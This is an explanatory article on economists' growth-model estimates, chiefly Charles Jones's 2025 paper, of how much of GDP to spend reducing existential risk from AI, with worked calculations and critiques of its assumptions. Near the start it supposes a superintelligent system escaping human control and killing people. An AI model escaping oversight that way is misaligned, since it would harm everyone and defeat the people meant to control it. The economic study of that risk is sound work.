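# Growth-model estimates of how much of GDP to spend on reducing AI existential risk

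## The question and the economics behind it

Several economists have used standard models of consumption, growth and the value of life to estimate how much a society should spend each year to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) destroys it. They express the answer as a mitigation share, which is a fraction of GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year. A mitigation share of 1% would mean that the United States should spend $1 of every $100 it produces on preventing an AI catastrophe. Existential risk usually means the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but in the best-known of these calculations it means the chance that everyone dies.

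Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford's business school, ran ten million simulations for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In 65% of them, the optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP every year for about a decade, even with no weight given to future generations. For the US economy, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for the business school. The optimal share averages 8.1% of GDP across all the simulations, but it is exactly zero in a third of them. The 65% figure depends on the ranges from which Jones chose to draw his inputs.

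Jones considers two kinds of disaster. Someone might use AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a superintelligent system might escape human control and wipe people out. His model represents both with a single probability.

Jones writes that he at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but then found a way to approach it through Covid-19. The pandemic posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and in response the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. If people accept that loss to address a 0.3% risk, they would presumably pay a good deal to reduce a 1% risk from AI. Jones is right not to rely heavily on the analogy, because nobody had worked out beforehand that 4% was the right amount to give up.

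### The concepts

Jones's model starts from a *representative agent*, one average person who stands in for the whole US population. This person has about $85,000 a year, equal to US GDP per head, to divide between consumption and safety.

A *utility function* converts that person's consumption into a number for how well off they are. It has diminishing returns, so an extra $1,000 helps someone who lives on $20,000 a year more than someone who lives on $200,000. *Relative risk aversion* (θ) sets how fast the returns fall. Jones uses θ = 2, which means that doubling a person's consumption makes their next dollar worth a quarter as much to them. Each further dollar spent on safety therefore reduces well-being by more than the last, because it leaves less to consume. Diminishing returns also mean that as people grow richer, staying alive gains value relative to buying more things, a point Jones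 had already developed in a 2016 paper on growth and dangerous technologies.

A *discount factor* reduces the weight given to benefits that arrive later. Jones uses 0.99 a year, so $100 of benefit ten years away counts as about $90 today.

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the rate at which people or governments trade money for small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per life saved. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of workers who receive an extra $600 a year for facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Their VSL is $600 divided by 1/10,000, or $6 million. Because the VSL is based on small risks, it isn't the amount a worker would accept for certain death. US agencies now use a VSL of around $10 million when they evaluate safety rules.

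An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If the elasticity of extinction risk with respect to spending is 0.2, then spending 10% more cuts the risk by 2%, for example from 1% to 0.98%. Jones's quick calculation assumes an elasticity of at least 0.01, and his full model mostly produces values around 0.2. Economists have inferred the VSL from many studies of what people accept and pay in real markets, whereas Jones says only that his lower bound for the elasticity "seems plausible".

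A *social planner* is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone and counts everyone's welfare. An AI company may keep racing if slowing down would lose it the lead, whereas a planner in charge of all the companies would slow them down together. Jones describes the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes the sensible choice for itself and all of them end up worse off.

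Jones's representative agent behaves much more like a planner than a private individual, because Jones assumes that everyone pays the same amount and calculates what the combined total buys. One American who gave up $850 alone, 1% of GDP per head, would have almost no effect on the odds of extinction and would do better to keep the money. The 1% figure is therefore advice to a government, or to a population that acts together. Jones calls his baseline "selfish" because people now alive count only their own lives, not their descendants'.

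### Willingness to pay, optimal spending and acceptable risk

*Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most someone would give up to eliminate a risk. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The sum can be this large because it protects the whole of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, and can be paid over many years. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head, close to the 5% that Jones gives in his abstract. However, the calculation values a 1% risk using a price that people reveal when they face risks near 1 in 10,000, which are a hundred times smaller.

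*Optimal spending*, unlike WTP, depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Suppose one safety programme would halve the 1% risk for $5,000 a person, and a second would remove the other half for $60,000. Removing each half is worth $50,000 a person, so only the first programme is worth funding. Optimal spending is therefore $5,000 a person, a twentieth of the WTP. If neither programme worked, optimal spending would be zero, but the WTP would still be $100,000.

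The same gap explains why optimal spending is zero in a third of Jones's simulations. The agent in those runs would still pay something to eliminate the risk, but even the first dollar of safety spending reduces it too little to be worthwhile. Any argument that goes straight from "a life is worth $10 million" to "spend 5% of GDP" ignores how effective the spending is. Jones says that the WTP must be adjusted for effectiveness before it can be read as a budget.

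Such figures can differ widely, as they did for Covid-19. Using an early estimate of a 0.44% death rate, Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated in 2020 that society would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The actual loss of output was about 4% of GDP. The 28% is a willingness to pay (WTP) and the 4% is the output lost, so neither is an estimate of how much the country should have spent.

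The *largest risk worth accepting in exchange for growth* is a probability, while the other two quantities are sums of money. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) asks how large a one-time chance of killing everyone people would tolerate if AI raised growth to 10% a year. He found that they might accept a fairly large one if AI also reduced mortality. Someone could accept that risk and still support spending hundreds of billions of dollars on safety, just as a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation may still pay for a better surgeon. The 2025 paper assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and estimates only how much to spend on making it less dangerous, so its 1% figure is not evidence about whether building the technology is a good idea.

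### From asteroids to AI

Economists were slow to study human extinction. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh attributes this to the discipline's tools, which suit small changes and risks that can be priced. Extinction is a huge loss whose probability nobody can specify in the way an insurer would. Leigh grants that this makes expected-value calculations harder to apply, but argues that giving up cost-benefit analysis would leave no disciplined way to assess the scale of the loss. Roughly the same trade-off applies to all the growth-model estimates, which provide a method for turning assumptions into a budget but do not make the assumptions about risk any less uncertain.

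Richard Posner, a US federal judge, made an early attempt at this question in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), the book examines four dangers (asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism), but not AI, and argues that each of the four deserves more thought and response than it gets. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* gives Posner's rule of thumb that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability.

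In a talk that Reason reported, Posner gave the example of terrorists releasing a plague that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths cost $700 trillion, and he added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Posner's rule sets the budget at the cost of the attack times its probability, so $2 billion is right only if the chance of the attack is 1 in 500,000 a year. He meant the example to make current spending look small, and it does. But cost times probability is an expected loss, the same kind of quantity as a willingness to pay (WTP). The rule therefore gives the same budget whether the research works perfectly or does nothing.

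The other weak point was the dollar value placed on the whole human race. A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes Posner's estimate of $600 trillion for human extinction and calls it an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum*. Spread over the roughly 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, it comes to less than $100,000 each, a small fraction of the $7 million in the bioterrorism example. A press article reposted by Afflictor credits Posner with an illustrative total 560 times as large, $336 million billion, which he calculated by multiplying the value of a life by an estimate of the Earth's future population. The same article reports an objection from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that the approach ignores the value of unborn generations.

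Jason Matheny returned to the asteroid case in a 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*, estimating the cost-effectiveness of preventing an impact large enough to cause extinction. Jones cites both Posner and Matheny as predecessors who used the value of life to argue that willingness to pay to avoid extinction is high. Jones compares what an average person gives up with what the same person stands to lose, so he doesn't need to add up the value of all human lives, and population size largely drops out of the calculation. His baseline sets the value of future generations at zero.

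Shulman and Thornley defend that last choice on political grounds in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Longtermism is the view that the enormous number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Shulman and Thornley say democratic governments cannot base policy on one prominent longtermist argument, which would have them reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do. Jones reaches the same conclusion for AI and estimates how much to spend.

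Jones circulated a preliminary draft, version 0.2, on 26 January 2025. Version 0.5 followed on 17 March, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main US network of academic economists, issued the paper that year as Working Paper 33602. The baseline results did not change between January and March, but the language became more cautious. From the same rough calculation, Jones concluded in January that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal" and in March that it "could be optimal". The wording in the abstract likewise changed from "is optimal" to "can be justified".

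Jones presented the paper at a conference at Stanford in September 2025. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, the NBER collected the conference papers in a book because journals might have taken years to publish them. Jones's paper became chapter 16 of that book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) edited for the University of Chicago Press. Judith Chevalier responded to the paper in *Comment on "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025).

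Jones has since gone to work for Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. His article *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) opens the AI symposium in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). The author note published with the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), discloses that Anthropic contacted him about a job once the article was finished and in proofs. He would take leave from Stanford and the NBER and work as a paid Anthropic employee from 30 June 2026.

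The spending estimate predates Anthropic's approach by at least several months. Jones's *Curriculum Vita* (2026) dates version 2.0 of the paper to September 2025 and lists the journal article as still in preparation the following January. It also lists an earlier tie that is more relevant to the subject. Since June 2024 Jones had been a senior research affiliate of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published some of the work on existential risk and growth that he cites. His move was one of several. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and July 2026, and that some observers worry about how corporate backing affects research.

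## Jones's model and how it produces a spending share

### One choice between consumption and safety

Jones reduces the question to a single decision. The representative agent has an income y and splits it between consumption c and safety spending x. A period of T years goes by, and at the end of it humanity either dies out or survives. The agent picks the x that makes this sum as large as possible:

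u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

The term u(c) is well-being from consumption during the period. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as safety spending x rises, and 1 − δ(x) is the probability of survival. V is the well-being the agent can expect over the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts it to the present. Safety spending reduces the agent's consumption during the period whether or not a catastrophe follows. In return, it slightly raises the chance that the agent receives V, which is very large.

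The utility function is u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), which becomes ū − 1/c when θ = 2. The constant ū doesn't affect how the agent trades one dollar of consumption against another, but it sets how much better life is than death. Without it, utility would always be negative, and extinction would count as an improvement. Jones doesn't have to choose ū directly, because the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how much people want to stay alive.

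Suppose the agent moves one more dollar from consumption to safety. Well-being now falls by u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, which is the extra well-being that one more dollar of consumption brings. The probability of extinction falls by −δ′(x), where δ′(x) is the slope of the risk curve (the slope is negative, so the minus sign makes the reduction a positive number). Multiplying that reduction by βV gives its value. The agent should keep moving dollars until the loss equals the gain:

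u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Economists call this a first-order condition. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York expresses it in dollars in his slides on the paper, Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. The year on the title slide must be a mistake, since the paper dates from 2025. Dividing βV by u′(c) gives the dollar value of a life, so at a VSL of $10 million the condition becomes −δ′(x) = 1/$10 million. The agent should keep spending until another dollar per person lowers the chance of extinction by only one in ten million. A dollar from each of 340 million Americans is $340 million, so a safety programme costing that much is worth funding if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

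### From the condition to a share of income

To get a spending share, multiply both sides of the condition by x and divide both by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c, spending relative to consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). On the right side, replace −δ′(x)x with η × δ(x), where η is the elasticity of extinction risk with respect to spending. The result is

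s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

or, in words, elasticity times risk times the value of life, with the value of life measured as a multiple of consumption.

Jones roughly estimates each factor. He takes an elasticity of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%. He calculates the value of life by dividing $10 million by annual US consumption per person, about $56,000, which gives roughly 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

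The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Jones's slides for an NBER meeting in July 2025 use an elasticity ten times higher (0.1) and a risk ten times lower (0.1%), so the result is still 1.8%. His August slides return to 0.01 and 1%. Lashkari writes the same calculation as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 a person, and puts question marks over the 0.01.

The elasticity and the remaining risk both depend on how much the agent spends, which is what we are solving for. Finding s therefore requires a formula for how risk changes across all levels of spending.

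### The risk function

The formula Jones chooses is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

With no spending, the exponential term equals one and the risk is δ0. Spending cannot reduce the part (1 − φ)δ0. The rest, φδ0, shrinks towards zero as total spending Nx grows, where N people each contribute x. Jones sets N to 1, so x is the whole population's contribution.

The parameter α controls how fast the mitigable risk shrinks. Few people have intuitions about α, so Jones sets it through ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that one full year's GDP would remove. He counts income over the whole period as one unit, which makes a single year's GDP 1/T of a unit. If spending that amount leaves a fraction 1 − ξ of the mitigable risk, then exp(−αN/T) = 1 − ξ, and so

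αN = −T·log(1 − ξ)

where log is the natural logarithm. These are the baseline values:

| Input | Symbol | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction with no safety spending | δ0 | 1% |
| Part of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | φ | 0.5 |
| Part of the mitigable risk that one year's GDP would remove | ξ | 0.5 |
| Value of a statistical life | VSL | $10 million (180 years of consumption) |
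| Years until the risk is realised | T | 10 |
| Relative risk aversion | θ | 2 |
| Discount factor per year | | 0.99 |

Jones chose the values of δ0, φ and ξ himself. At these values, spending a year's GDP on safety would cut the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625% and a third to about 0.56%, but no amount of spending would bring it below 0.5%.

Because the curve is exponential, returns diminish steadily, with each year's worth of GDP spent removing half of the remaining mitigable risk. The first dollar also has a limited return under this curve, and if that return is too low, the best budget is exactly zero. If the curve started out vertical, with the first few dollars extraordinarily effective, some spending would always be worthwhile. The zeros in a third of Jones's simulations therefore result partly from the curve he chose and partly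 from the inputs he drew.

### The baseline by hand

With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, αN is 10 × 0.693, or 6.93.

The value of life needs two adjustments. Jones considers a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, who will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. This reduces the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Discounting over ten years then multiplies it by 0.99^10, or 0.904, which leaves about 122.

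Putting the risk function into the first-order condition gives

exp(αNs) = αN × φ × δ0 × 122 × (1 − s)²

The squared term is there because θ = 2 and consumption falls to 1 − s. Multiplying 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 gives 4.23, so the equation to solve is

exp(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

No rearrangement isolates s, but trial and error finds it quickly.

| Share of GDP (s) | exp(6.93s) | 4.23(1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|
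| 0% | 1.00 | 4.23 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 3.43 |
| 15.8% | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 2.71 |

Wherever the right-hand column is larger, another dollar spent on safety is worth more than it costs. At 10% of GDP, that dollar returns about $1.70. The columns are equal at 15.8% of GDP, which is the share Jones reports and applies to each of the ten years. Spending that share removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk and lowers the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

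The elasticity at that point is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 in the rough calculation. This is the main reason the full model gives 15.8% and the rough calculation gives 1.8%. The higher elasticity comes from Jones's choice of ξ and the exponential curve, not from measurements of safety work.

Better technology does not always raise the optimal spending share. The share drops to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the mitigable risk. It also drops, to 12.5%, if that spending would remove 80%, because the agent can remove most of the mitigable risk for less money and further spending would remove little more.

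### The shortcut and where it breaks down

Jones also offers a formula that needs no trial and error. It treats the exponential as a straight line, exp(αNs) ≈ 1 + αNs, and it ignores the rising value of consumption as spending grows. It also replaces αN with ξT, which is close when ξ is small. The condition then becomes

s ≈ φδ0βV/(u′(y)y) − 1/(ξT)

The first term is the willingness to pay (WTP) to remove all the mitigable risk. At the baseline, it is 0.5 × 1% × about 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. The subtracted term adjusts for how effective the spending is, and its baseline value is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The shortcut therefore gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40% of GDP, while the exact answer is 15.8%.

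Jones says that 40% is too large for the approximations to hold, and the numbers support this. At s = 40%, the exponential is about 16 but its linear approximation is only 3.8, which misses most of the fall in returns. The approximations also hold the value of a dollar of consumption constant, although someone who has given up 40% of their income values it almost three times as much as before.

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) ran into the same difficulty with Covid-19 in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*. They multiplied a death rate of 0.81% by 14.5 lost years of life per victim and by six, the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. This implied that society would give up 70.5% of a year's consumption to avoid the deaths. The figure fell to 41.3% once they accounted for the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

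The shortcut is more accurate when the risk is lower, because the best share is then small and both curves are nearly straight over that range. At a risk of 0.5% it gives 10%, and the exact answer is 8.3%. Jones calls this relatively good, but part of the agreement is luck. Replacing αN = 6.93 with ξT = 5 understates how effective spending is, which offsets some of the overestimate from the other two simplifications. With 6.93 put back, the shortcut gives 47% at a risk of 1% (the exact answer is 15.8%), 16% at 0.5% (8.3%) and 3.9% at 0.3% (2.7%).

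### When the best budget is zero

At zero spending, the first dollar costs u′(y) in lost consumption and brings αNφδ0βV in expected survival. If the gain is smaller than the cost, the agent should spend nothing, since every later dollar does less good than the first. With the same replacement of αN by ξT, the condition for a zero budget is

ξT × WTP < 1

The left side is roughly what the first dollar spent on safety returns. At the baseline it is 5 × 0.6 = 3 (the exact figure, from the worked example, is 4.23). Cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its baseline value lowers it to 0.6, which makes the optimal budget zero. An unmitigated risk of 0.1% lowers it to 0.3, and the optimal budget is again zero.

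The approximate condition is unreliable near the boundary. At a risk of 0.3% the product is 0.9, which suggests spending nothing, but the exact return on the first dollar is $1.27 and the best share is 2.7% of GDP. So the best share can rise from zero to a few percent of GDP over quite a narrow range of risks.

### Ten years of spending, one year of consumption

There is a mismatch of units in these calculations, and correcting it takes the baseline answer from 15.8% to zero.

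Jones counts income over the whole ten-year period as one unit when he calculates the effectiveness of spending, so a year's GDP is 1/T and αN is 6.93 rather than 0.693. But when he values a life, he counts a single year's consumption as one unit, which gives him 180 before the adjustments and 122 after them. On the ten-year scale, 122 years of consumption are only 12.2 units. The equation therefore counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy, but only one year of reduced consumption.

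Converting the share to dollars shows the error. Spending 15.8% of GDP is about $13,400 a year for each American, or $134,000 over the decade. That spending lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Removing all of the mitigable risk is worth only 0.6 of one year's GDP, or about 6% a year for ten years, so nobody should pay 15.8% a year to remove two-thirds of it. Jones's August 2025 slides imply much the same comparison. They state that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person.

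With 12.2 in place of 122, the first dollar spent on safety returns 42 cents, so the condition for a zero budget holds and the agent should spend nothing. The rough calculation also gives a smaller amount. An elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a VSL of $10 million justify spending $1,000 per person in total, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year if spread over a decade.

Lashkari writes the baseline result as 0.16 × $86,000, or about $14,000 a person. A single payment of that size would be a bargain for cutting risk by a third of a percentage point, but spending would have to be far more effective than in Jones's table to achieve that cut. A tenth of a year's GDP would have to remove half of the mitigable risk. Even then, the cost would be about 1.6% of GDP a year if spread over ten years, not 15.8%.

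The corrected equation can still justify large budgets, but only if the risk is higher than the 1% Jones uses. He presents that figure as conservative and already high enough to justify heavy spending. With the other inputs at their baseline values, some spending becomes worthwhile once the unmitigated risk passes about 2.4%. The optimal share is 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at 10%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and reaching his conclusion requires a risk closer to those answers. His simulations draw inputs for the same equation, so the unit mismatch also affects his finding that at least 1% of GDP is optimal in 65% of cases.

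A smaller mismatch also raises the spending share. The 180 comes from dividing $10 million by consumption per person ($56,000), but Jones states his results as shares of GDP ($85,000 per person). He treats the two as equal in the model. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives about 118, and that change alone would lower his 15.8% to roughly 11%.

### What Jones leaves out by design

Because Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, x reduces only consumption during the period and the risk at the end of it. Jones treats income as an "exogenous endowment", meaning that it is set outside the model. AI may make income grow quickly, but spending more on safety doesn't slow that growth or delay the technology. Once the danger has passed, the agent stops spending on safety and consumes all its income.

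This suits some kinds of safety work better than others. Paying researchers to study how models behave need not delay anything. A rule that keeps a company from training its next model until it passes certain tests does cause delay, and x does not include the cost of the lost time. Lashkari doubts that safety work can be separated from AI development, because most of the proposals in a well-known 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would affect both. Jones's closing questions raise the same problem. He asks whether to slow down and invest in safety research, and whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to pay for it. A GPU tax would raise money for safety and make AI development more expensive, but his model can represent only the first effect.

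The omission could bias the result in either direction. If safety measures delay cures and growth, society gives up more than x and the best budget is smaller. If the delay itself reduces danger, the measures lower risk by more than δ(x) implies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study this trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Safety lowers the risk but delays AI, and giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner. So if AI companies received public money for safety, they might move their own money into speed.

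*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) quantifies the same trade-off for a single lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month takeoff to systems that outperform top experts. The computing power that serves customers corresponds to consumption in growth models. If the lab moves some of it to safety research, capabilities arrive on the original dates, which is close to Jones's set-up. If the lab takes computing power from capability research instead, capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also exposes society to dangerous systems for longer and delays the benefits.

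In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Safety work that takes computing power only from customer services cuts it to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research does less than one percentage point better, so Jones loses little there by ignoring slowdowns. But customers give up only 11.5% of their services in that scenario. Once they give up 34.5%, taking more computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however useful the finished technology would be to them. The probabilities are scenario inputs, not forecasts, and a share of a lab's services is not a share of GDP, but the result suggests that Jones's simplification is safest for small budgets and weakest for the very large ones.

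Jones also treats the danger as a single event at a known date. A dollar spent in the first year does as much good as a dollar spent in the tenth, and nobody learns anything along the way. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later risk, so more of the effort should come early. Lashkari points out that decisions about adopting AI and information about its dangers develop together, which would let a government start with a modest budget and revise it. He also asks whether a planner who doesn't trust any one probability should prepare for the worst case in a plausible range. Doing so would raise the budget if the worst case is a high risk that spending can reduce, but not if spending can't reduce it.

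The model doesn't specify who pays. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) suggests that the natural extension is for each national government to spend in proportion to its country's GDP. But extinction would kill everyone, so a country that pays for safety shares the benefit with countries that pay nothing. The effectiveness parameter ξ is defined for spending a full year's GDP of the model's whole population. If that population is the world and only the United States contributes, the same percentage of American GDP buys a much smaller reduction in risk.

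## The value of life, discounting and future generations

The value of life has more evidence behind it than any other input in Jones's equation. It is less clear whether a price for small, separate risks still applies when everyone could die at once.

### From wages to years of consumption

Economists estimate the VSL from wages by comparing workers who face different fatality rates, controlling for schooling, experience and other factors that affect pay. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on these wage studies, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for a little more safety. Researchers also estimate the VSL from what people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags.

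Jones's $10 million is slightly below recent official figures. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency used about $12.2 million. Academic estimates vary more. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the range at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption and the average at about 7 times, which was $11.2 million in 2017. They cite one study of airbags and used-car prices and another of married couples' job choices, both of which give values between $9 million and $13 million. But soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist for a bonus behaved as if they valued their lives at only $3 million to $4 million. People who join an army may mind danger less than most, so the soldiers' figure is probably too low for the whole population.

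In Jones's model, $10 million equals 180 years of consumption. Over the 40 years that a 40-year-old has left, that makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption, or $250,000. A year of life is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the VSL measures life against the last dollar they spend, which is the one they would miss least. They would give up a restaurant meal for a little safety, but would want far more safety in return for giving up their rent.

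The latest estimates of the value of a year of life are higher. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University's law school, puts it at $600,000 to $800,000 with a 3% discount rate, and somewhat lower when he adjusts fatality rates for age, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). The fair comparison is with about $430,000, which is $10 million spread over 40 years at the same discount rate. If Viscusi's range replaces Jones's value of life and the 3% rate applies throughout, the optimal share rises from 15.8% of GDP to between 18.5% and 21.5%.

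Jones tries VSLs above and below $10 million. A VSL of $5 million, for anyone who thinks the usual estimates are too high, gives an optimal share of 8.3% of GDP. A VSL of $15 million, which allows for some of the benefits of AI such as longer lives, gives 20.2%. Even the soldiers' VSL gives 3% to 6%. On these numbers, no plausible VSL brings the optimal share below 1%.

However, all these shares come from Jones's published equation, which has mismatched units. When the equation includes all ten years of cost, the optimal share is zero at a VSL of $5 million, $10 million or $15 million. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the VSL would have to exceed about $24 million for any spending to be worthwhile.

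The published baseline of 15.8% also falls, to about 11%, if GDP per head replaces consumption per head in the value of life. GDP is larger because Americans also invest and pay for government, while people in the model either consume their income or spend it on safety. Treating 15.8% as a share of consumption gives a similar figure, about $8,850 a person, or a little over 10% of GDP.

### Risk aversion and the discount rate

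In a model like this, relative risk aversion (θ) usually sets how quickly extra consumption loses value and helps to determine how much life is worth compared with consumption. Jones fixes the value of life at $10 million, so in his model θ only controls how much welfare falls when people give up a large share of consumption. He sets θ to 2, but the choice hardly affects the result: solving his equation again gives an optimal share of 18% with θ = 1 and 14% with θ = 3. The choice matters much more in models where growth is at stake.

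Lashkari points out that θ = 2 conflicts with the evidence on the VSL. In Jones's utility function, a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by slightly more than θ%, so θ = 2 means a rise of over 2%. The studies that Lashkari cites find a rise of 0.5% to 1%, which implies a θ between 0.3 and 0.8. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge the same conflict in their own model. A θ of 0.5 would raise Jones's baseline to about 19%, so the conflict is no reason to spend less, but it makes it harder to say how much people would pay for safety in a much richer economy.

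Official discount rates are higher than the 1% a year that Jones uses. Shulman and Thornley report that the EPA uses 2% and 3%, and that the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. If only the rate for the ten-year wait changes, Jones's baseline falls to about 14% of GDP at a 3% rate and to just under 10% at a 7% rate.

Even that overstates the effect of a 3% discount rate. Jones cuts the value of life by 25% to account for the ten years that pass before the danger arrives. Those years are lost from the end of life, so a person who discounts the future cares less about them. At 3%, the cut should be only 15%. Using 3% for both steps gives an optimal share of 15% of GDP, almost the same as the original estimate.

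The discount rate has a much larger effect on the value of a single year of life. Viscusi calls this effect pivotal in the abstract, reporting that the value more than doubles at a 10% rate and is substantially lower with no discounting. But Jones needs the total value of all remaining years, which wage studies estimate directly.

### What Covid-19 can and cannot show

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide. Jones compares the 4% of GDP that the United States lost with a mortality risk of 0.3%.

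Estimating a value of life from the 4% of GDP lost during Covid-19 requires the number of deaths avoided, which the comparison with a 0.3% risk of death leaves out. The loss was about $3,400 a person. If it had eliminated a 0.3% risk of death, Americans would have paid about $1.1 million for each life saved, which is roughly a ninth of the official value of a statistical life (VSL) and much less than the value Jones uses. But 0.3% is close to the share of Americans who died even with the lost output, so it doesn't measure how much the risk fell.

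Jones writes that the pandemic analogy has many limitations, one of which is that the pandemic was fairly short. He told Gilson that, whether or not the country spent the right amount, fairly large sums are easy to justify when people would otherwise die.

Chevalier points out another difference, which is that nobody can buy private protection from extinction. People who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. The difference matters because much of the slump in spring 2020 came from people's own decisions to stay away from shops and workplaces. Those decisions also changed quickly. In late December the daily death rate was 20% above its spring peak, but economic activity had stayed roughly constant. If Americans gave up so much less for a higher risk within the same year, the 4% can't be a stable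 measure of what they will pay for safety.

Hall and colleagues' estimate that society would give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid the pandemic is a better guide, because it starts from the value of life rather than from what people happened to do. At a death rate of 0.44%, they value the lives lost at 38% of a year's consumption. With θ = 2, giving up a fraction w of one year's consumption reduces well-being by as much as losing w/(1 − w) would if every dollar lost mattered as much as the first. Setting w/(1 − w) equal to 0.38 gives w = 28%.

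The same method reduces Jones's $100,000 willingness to pay for removing a 1% risk to about $36,000 if people had to pay all at once. At 180 years of consumption per life, removing a 1% risk is worth 1.8 years of consumption. Setting w/(1 − w) to 1.8 gives w = 64%, the largest share of one year's consumption people would give up. They would pay more in total if the payments were spread out, because each dollar would be less painful to give up. Over ten years they would give up at most about 15% of consumption a year, or 10% of GDP, and over twenty years about 8%, or a little over 5% of GDP. Jones's rough figures of 10% and 5% are therefore about right if they describe the most people would pay to remove the whole risk.

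### A price for small risks applied to everyone

Martin and Pindyck stress that the VSL applies only to small changes in the chance of survival. They cite a study of health spending by about 8,000 people that estimated a VSL of $8.4 million but a "gunpoint" value of only $447,000. The gunpoint value is what a person would pay to escape certain death. It is lower because people can't pay more than they have.

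A 1% risk is much larger than the risks in wage studies, but far smaller than the risk someone faces at gunpoint. Someone who will probably die has less use for savings and so will pay more to improve their odds, which economists call the "dead anyway" effect. This works in the other direction, but if money is worthless to the dead, a 1% chance of death raises the VSL by only about 1%. The VSL is less reliable here mainly because the payment is large enough to change how much a dollar is worth to the person paying.

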